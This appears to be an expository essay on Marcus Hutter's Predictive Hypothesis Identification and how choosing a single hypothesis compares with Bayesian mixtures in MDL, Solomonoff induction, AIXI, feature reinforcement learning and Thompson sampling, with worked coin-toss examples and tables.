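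The difference can still matter in small samples. With 20 observations, ML overestimates the shape parameter of the Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes, by about 7% on average. Makalic and Schmidt simulated 100,000 samples of this size for each of 20 shape values, and the Wallace-Freeman estimate, with weakly informative priors, had a much smaller bias at every value. They measured errors in the parameter, not the quality of predictions.

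### Sets of parameter values

As the batch length $m$ grows, the overlap also increasingly favours composite hypotheses over single points. A single bias overlaps noticeably with the truth only if the two are within about $1/\sqrt m$ of each other, so its average overlap shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$. A set that contains the true bias also spreads its prior weight over its other members, which lowers the probability it gives to the data by a factor of order $1/\sqrt m$. Because Hellinger distance uses square roots of probabilities, the set's overlap shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$. With $d$ parameters, the rates are $m^{-d/2}$ for a point and $m^{-d/4}$ for a set.

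"Don't know" must therefore beat any single point if the batch is long enough, however strongly the past data support that point. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, by Hutter's formulas, "don't know" overtakes "fair" only when the batch reaches roughly 26,000 future tosses.

Between two sets, the rate is the same and the constant in front decides. Under the Jeffreys prior, the best set maximises

$$\sqrt{p(D|\Theta)\,P(\Theta|D)},$$

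the geometric mean of the composite likelihood and the posterior probability. Posterior probability alone would favour the largest set available, and composite likelihood alone the single best-fitting point. Their product is largest for something in between.

Up to a constant factor, the geometric mean equals the posterior probability divided by the square root of the prior probability. Here is that score for some intervals after 50 heads in 100 tosses, using a uniform prior as in Hutter's coin example. The choice of prior makes little difference here because the posterior is so concentrated around 1/2.

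| Interval for the bias | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 2.25 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 2.14 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57, or 1.4 posterior standard deviations on either side of the middle. Hutter also proves that if we allow any set, not just intervals, the best one contains every parameter value whose likelihood is above some threshold, because such a set has the most posterior probability for a given prior probability, so we only need to search for the best threshold.

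The score goes to zero as the interval shrinks to a point, so this rule does not reduce to IMAP for very small sets. One has to first decide whether to keep a point or a set.

These results use the posterior-averaged loss. Hutter remarks that the loss against the full Bayesian average gives the same best point but a somewhat different best set. For the coin, this second loss amounts to comparing two distributions over the bias, the uniform distribution on a candidate interval and the posterior, because an endless batch of flips would determine the bias. The two overlap most when the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, which contains about 95% of the posterior.

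### Short batches: the mean, then the variance

Now suppose that $n$ is far larger than $m$. The posterior is narrow, and within it the probability $p(x|\theta)$ of any future sequence is almost a straight line in $\theta$. The average of a straight line depends only on the mean of $\theta$, so a hypothesis with the same mean as the posterior already predicts nearly the same as the full average. Once the means agree, the largest remaining difference comes from the curvature:

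$$p(x|\Theta)-p(x|D)\approx\tfrac12\,p''(x|\bar\theta)\,\big(v_\Theta-v_D\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the posterior mean, $v_D$ is the posterior variance and $v_\Theta$ is the variance of the prior restricted to the set.

PHI then reduces to what Hutter calls sequential moment fitting. This procedure keeps the available hypotheses whose mean is closest to the posterior mean, then those among them whose variance is closest, and continues with higher moments if more than one hypothesis remains. Each step typically reduces the remaining error by a factor of order $1/\sqrt n$. The procedure involves neither $m$ nor the distance, so these two choices, which PHI normally requires, no longer affect the result. Hutter proves this for one parameter under smoothness conditions, and the data need not be independent.

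When there are equal numbers of heads and tails, "fair" and "don't know" both have mean 1/2, so the choice between them depends on the variances. The variance is 0 for "fair", 1/12 for "don't know" and $1/(4(n+3))$ for the posterior. Once $n$ exceeds 3, the posterior variance is closer to 0 than to 1/12, so the choice switches to "fair" at the same $n$ as it did for two future tosses.

An interval with a uniform prior can match both moments. Its variance is its squared width divided by 12, so its half-width must be $\sqrt3$ posterior standard deviations. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the interval is 0.41 to 0.59 and contains about 92% of the posterior. After 0101, it is 0.17 to 0.83, the interval that reproduced the full average's forecast for two tosses. That match does not require a large $n$, because the probability of any two-toss sequence is a quadratic function of the bias, so its average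 depends only on the first two moments.

### The link with MDL

Under the Jeffreys prior, taking the negative logarithm of the average overlap for a single parameter value gives, apart from a constant,

$$-\log p(D|\theta)+\frac d2\log\frac{m}{8\pi}+\log J,\qquad J=\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

MDL leads to a very similar expression. One of its main modern codes, normalised maximum likelihood, takes the highest probability that any member of a model gives to each possible data set and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Grünwald and Roos give its approximate code length for large samples, which is the expression above with $n/2\pi$ in place of $m/8\pi$ and the ML estimate in place of $\theta$. The two agree when $m=4n$. Hutter suggests that MDL might therefore approximately minimise the predictive Hellinger loss when the number of predictions is comparable to the number of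 observations.

But the matching terms don't affect which parameter value PHI selects. For 100 coin tosses they add about 3.6 bits whatever the bias, so the expression is smallest at the ML estimate for every $m$. Grünwald and Roos explain that in MDL these terms matter when comparing whole models but don't affect the estimate of a parameter within one. PHI would treat whole models as composite hypotheses, for which the overlap shrinks at a different rate and the formula differs.

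The approximation also fails where the two expressions meet, because the derivation assumed that $m$ was far larger than $n$. With one parameter and large $n$, the long-batch formula gives an average overlap of $\sqrt{4n/m}$ at the peak of the posterior. This equals 1 at $m=4n$, which would mean that a single value predicts with no loss. Keeping the width of the posterior in the calculation gives $1/\sqrt{1+m/4n}$ instead, so the overlap at $m=4n$ is 0.71 and the loss is about 0.59. The match also requires the Jeffreys prior.

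Hutter concedes that the relation to MDL "stands on shaky grounds" for several reasons, which he does not list. Yet the paper's conclusion includes MDL for $m\approx n$ among the methods that PHI justifies, alongside MAP and ML for long batches and moment fitting for short ones. The derivation does not support treating MDL as equally justified.

A sounder connection for countable classes follows from the same overlap calculation. If the candidates are separate points instead of a continuum, any two can be distinguished using a long enough batch, so the overlap between different hypotheses goes to zero as the batch grows. A hypothesis's average overlap then reduces to its own posterior probability, so PHI with Hellinger distance selects the most probable hypothesis. Two-part MDL selects the same hypothesis in a countable class, but the agreement requires $m$ to be far larger than $n$, not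 close to it.

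## Single hypotheses and mixtures in Solomonoff induction and universal AI

Hutter's best-known work concerns the countable class of all hypotheses that a computer program can express. He uses a mixture of all of them as his standard, and in his papers on MDL he measures how much worse a single hypothesis predicts than the mixture.

### A mixture over every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff first published in 1964. It is a Bayes mixture in which the hypotheses are computer programs and short programs get more prior weight. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to a sequence beginning with $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, the mixture is

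$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

A 10-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit hypothesis with about a millionth. The probability that the next symbol after $x$ is $a$ is $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$, the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter* connects the scheme with Occam's razor, because simple hypotheses get more weight, and with Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations, because the mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The method assumes only that the data come from some computable probability distribution. No program can compute the mixture exactly, so any practical version is an approximation.

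AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this from prediction to action. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis is now an environment, which gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. AIXI follows the plan $\pi$ with the highest expected reward under the mixture of all computable environments:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}=\arg\max_\pi\;E_\xi^\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma_k r_k\Big],$$

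where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount $\gamma_k$ makes distant rewards count for less.

*Predictive Hypothesis Identification* cites Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI to support using the predictive distribution as the standard for prediction. It also takes from this programme a progression from estimation to prediction to action, and places PHI between ordinary parameter estimation and optimal decision making. But it does not use Solomonoff's prior. Its theorems for long batches assume independent, identically distributed data and a likelihood that varies smoothly with a real-valued parameter, which a list of programs does not have.

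### What PHI does with a countable list

The PHI paper does not work out the countable case, so what follows is a derivation from its definition of the loss. Let $w_i$ be the posterior weight of hypothesis $i$, and let $\rho_{ij}(m)$ be the overlap between hypotheses $i$ and $j$ over $m$ future observations. With Hellinger distance, PHI maximises the average overlap with the truth,

$$A_i(m)=w_i+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,\rho_{ij}(m).$$

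If a long enough batch can distinguish any two hypotheses, only $w_i$ remains in the limit, which gives the MAP choice again. Measuring the loss against the mixture instead leads to the same choice, because the overlap tends to $\sqrt{w_i}$.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7, with posterior weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The mixture gives the next toss a 0.47 probability of heads. The average overlaps are as follows.

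| Future tosses | Coin 0.2 | Coin 0.6 | Coin 0.7 | PHI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.743 | 0.677 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.6, by a hair |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.2 |

For a short batch, 0.6 is a good choice because it also predicts fairly well if the true value is 0.7. That advantage disappears once the batch is long enough to distinguish the two values. PHI selects 0.2 for batches of 199 or more tosses, even though the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.6. With reverse KL distance, PHI would select 0.6 for every batch length.

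PHI can also avoid this by choosing a composite hypothesis. Suppose nobody has tossed the coin yet, so the three weights are prior weights. For an endless batch, "0.6 or 0.7" has an average overlap of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 of the 0.2 coin, and "any of the three" has 0.58. The tosses in the batch can still reveal which member of a composite hypothesis is right.

PHI and MAP can also disagree in the limit when some hypotheses never become distinguishable. Two programs may give different probabilities to the data already seen but identical ones to everything that follows. Their overlap stays at 1, so their weights add up. If each has weight 0.3, PHI prefers either of them to a rival with weight 0.4, whereas MAP and two-part MDL choose the rival. (For dependent data like these, each hypothesis has to condition its predictions on the past observations.)

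Solomonoff's full class contains its own mixture. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) mention the same property for the class of environments that AIXI uses, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. If the mixture is among the candidates, its loss against itself is zero, so PHI returns the full Bayesian answer. PHI is therefore useful only if the user limits the candidates to hypotheses that are easier to handle than the mixture.

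### The price of a single hypothesis

How much accuracy does one lose by predicting with a single program? Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error of the mixture, which Poland and Hutter state for any countable class. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, which must be in the class, and let $w_\mu$ be its prior weight. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}E\sum_a\big(\mu(a|x_{<t})-\xi(a|x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\ln\frac1{w_\mu},$$

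where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols.

The proof bounds the squared distance at each step by the KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with the mixture instead of the truth. Over the first $n$ steps, these extra losses add up to the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n}))$. The mixture contains the term $w_\mu\mu$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/w_\mu$.

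If the true program is 10 bits long, the mixture's total error over an infinite sequence is at most 6.9. For static MDL, which selects one hypothesis at each step and predicts with it alone, Poland and Hutter's bound is $21/w_\mu$, or 21,504 for the same program. Dynamic MDL, which searches for a new shortest description for every possible next symbol, has a bound of about 1,031 once its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Each extra bit in the true program adds 0.7 to the mixture's bound but doubles the bound for static MDL.

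These are upper limits, but an example in Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) shows that MDL sometimes does not do much better. Hypothesis $i$ is a sequence of $i$ ones followed by zeros forever, and its prior weight is proportional to $1/i^2$. Suppose the true sequence switches to zeros after 1,000 ones. After each of the first 999 ones, MDL selects the simplest hypothesis that still fits, which predicts a zero next. It therefore makes 999 wrong predictions in a row before it reaches the right hypothesis.

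A weighted majority vote of the same hypotheses makes only two mistakes. The first comes right after the first 1, because the hypothesis that switches there holds most of the weight. After that, the hypotheses that switch later always outweigh the one that switches next, so the vote is right until the actual switch, where it makes its second mistake.

The gap can also occur with coin flips. Poland and Hutter take a fair coin and $N$ others with biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2, and give every coin the same prior probability. When the fair coin generates the data, static MDL's total squared error grows in proportion to $N$. With 1,000 unfair coins it is at least 23.7, while the mixture's error is at most 6.9.

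But this case is much less harmful than the sequence of ones. The squared error falls roughly as $1/n$ for a very long time, so the total is large only because many tiny errors add up. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice. They also cite proofs that, for independent and identically distributed data, the error always decays quickly if the prior weights fall off fast enough. Hutter lists the general question of which classes and codes let MDL predict as well as Bayes as an open problem on his research page.

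The bounds also hold for Hellinger distance, but not for reverse KL distance with static MDL. Suppose a fair coin and a two-tailed coin are equally probable, and the fair one is actually being tossed. If the first toss lands tails, MDL selects the two-tailed coin, and the expected log loss is infinite.

### Predictions that merge with the truth

The error bounds concern one observation at a time. For an endless batch the relevant question is whether a single hypothesis can predict the whole infinite future. Hutter's 2009 paper measures this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, including events such as "all ravens from now on will be black". Hutter proves that, for any countable class containing the truth,

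$$\sup_A\big|\text{MDL}[A|x]-P[A|x]\big|\to 0$$

with probability 1 as the observed sequence $x$ grows. $P$ is the true distribution and MDL is the hypothesis selected from $x$. The theorem does not require the data to be independent or stationary.

MDL may never settle on one hypothesis. Hutter describes two hypotheses about a coin, one in which its bias is fixed and another in which the bias varies over time but approaches the same value. The variation can make the evidence favor each hypothesis in turn indefinitely, so MDL keeps switching between them. The switching does no harm because their predictions become indistinguishable.

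The theorem doesn't bound the speed of convergence, and no general bound is possible when the forecast covers an infinite future. Suppose one hypothesis predicts ones forever, and the true hypothesis predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros. If MDL starts with the all-ones hypothesis because it is simpler, the first $n$ observations won't reveal the mistake, and $n$ can be as large as we like. But if the forecast covers only the next $h$ observations and every hypothesis is a fixed sequence, the number of wrong forecasts is at most $h$ times the number of hypotheses simpler than the truth.

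Hellinger distance summed over all possible futures is at most the absolute distance, which is twice the total variation distance. In PHI, therefore, MDL's choice has almost no Hellinger loss against the truth given enough past data, even for an endless batch. This cannot happen with a continuous parameter, because an estimate is almost never exactly right and a long enough batch will reveal any error. The proof depends on the truth having positive weight, as it does in a countable class that contains it. Hutter calls countability the theorem's most severe restriction.

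He also gives a practical reason to accept slower learning. If the hypotheses are Markov decision processes, environments where the current state is all one needs to know about the past, then the selected hypothesis is one too, and standard methods can plan with it. A Bayes mixture of them generally lacks this simple structure.

### One state representation against a mixture of trees

Feature reinforcement learning applies this idea to agents. The agent searches for a map $\Phi$ that reduces its whole history to a manageable state, and then learns which action is best in each state. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, select the map by code length:

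$$\text{Cost}(\Phi)=\alpha\,CL(\text{states}\,|\,\text{actions})+(1-\alpha)\,CL(\text{rewards}\,|\,\text{states, actions}).$$

$CL$ is the length of a two-part code. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the code for the rewards counts nine times as much as the code for the states. They also reduced the part of the code that describes parameters to a tenth, because selecting the best map under the full penalty would require much more data. This is MDL adjusted to favour maps that predict rewards. Unlike PHI, it does not compare the map's predictions with those of a mixture.

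They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that keeps a mixture. Both methods use context trees, which specify how much recent history matters in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the recursion that makes the mixture affordable. At every node $s$ of a binary tree,

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{leaf}}+\tfrac12\,P_{s0}\,P_{s1},$$

where $P_{\text{leaf}}$ is the probability of the data if the tree stops at $s$, and $P_{s0}$ and $P_{s1}$ are the values at its two branches. At the root, this equals the average over all trees up to the chosen depth, with larger trees receiving less weight. There are 458,330 binary trees of depth five or less, but the recursion needs at most 63 nodes to average over them. The full Bayesian answer is therefore sometimes cheap to compute, even for an enormous class.

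The 2011 comparison used four small tasks. The feature agent took 5,000 random actions, searched for a good tree and then learned from further experience.

| Task | Difficulty | States in the selected tree | Result against MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Observations do not reveal the position | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps |
| Tiger | Listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps |
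| Cheese maze | Some cells look alike | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 89 | Comparable |

The feature agent needed minutes and MC-AIXI-CTW needed hours. But MC-AIXI-CTW also made a new plan at every step, while the feature agent only updated a table of action values, so the difference does not show how much computing time the mixture itself required. The tasks required only short-term memory and suited context trees, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged ten runs without reporting error bars. The experiment still shows that a single well-chosen representation can match a mixture over many on easy problems.

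### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

Choosing a single hypothesis has a further disadvantage for an agent, because its actions affect what it learns. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and another either always gives 1 (with probability 0.4) or always gives 0 (with probability 0.6). An agent that acts on the most probable hypothesis assumes that the second lever gives 0 and never tries it. An agent that plans with the mixture, as AIXI does, will try it once unless it discounts the future very steeply, because if the lever gives 1, the agent can collect that reward at every later step. Hutter similarly warns in his 2009 paper that although MDL eventually estimates the value of any fixed way of acting correctly, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate often fails to explore.

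Random exploration can repair this. According to Leike and colleagues, Lattimore and Hutter had shown that an MDL agent with bursts of random actions behaves optimally on average over time in any countable class of deterministic environments. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, needs no separate exploration. The agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best plan for that environment, and then draws again. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, it follows each plan long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, covering 99% takes 459 steps.

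They prove that in any countable class containing the true environment, the expected gap between the value of this policy and the best possible value goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) partly explains why. When the agent follows a good plan, the rewards tend to be better than overly pessimistic environments predicted, so those environments lose weight. The guarantee allows the agent to make bad mistakes forever, as long as they become ever less likely.

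AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring while its prior is still misleading. A sufficiently bad prior can make it follow almost any policy that earns some reward. Leike and colleagues also give an example in which it is sensible to stop exploring early. One lever gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the same 1% discount, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the lever that gives 0.999. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one. Compared with always pulling the best lever, Thompson sampling loses about 50 units of reward over 100 pulls, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1. Thompson sampling needs roughly 50,000 pulls to catch up.

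Exploring an environment with traps can do permanent damage, yet an agent with this kind of long-run guarantee has to try the traps in case they lead to something valuable. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discount meets some mild conditions. Like the theorem on MDL, their proof requires a countable class because the true environment must have positive prior probability.

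Mixtures remain central to Hutter's recent work. The 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, uses context tree weighting for Bayesian updating and sampling for planning, according to its abstract in Hutter's list of publications. Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent he designed with colleagues, replaces much of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own actions, but those predictions also come from a mixture. Hutter was an author of the 2009 paper on MDL, the 2011 paper on feature reinforcement learning and the 2016 paper on Thompson sampling, which all rely on a single hypothesis at a time. None of these three papers cites PHI.
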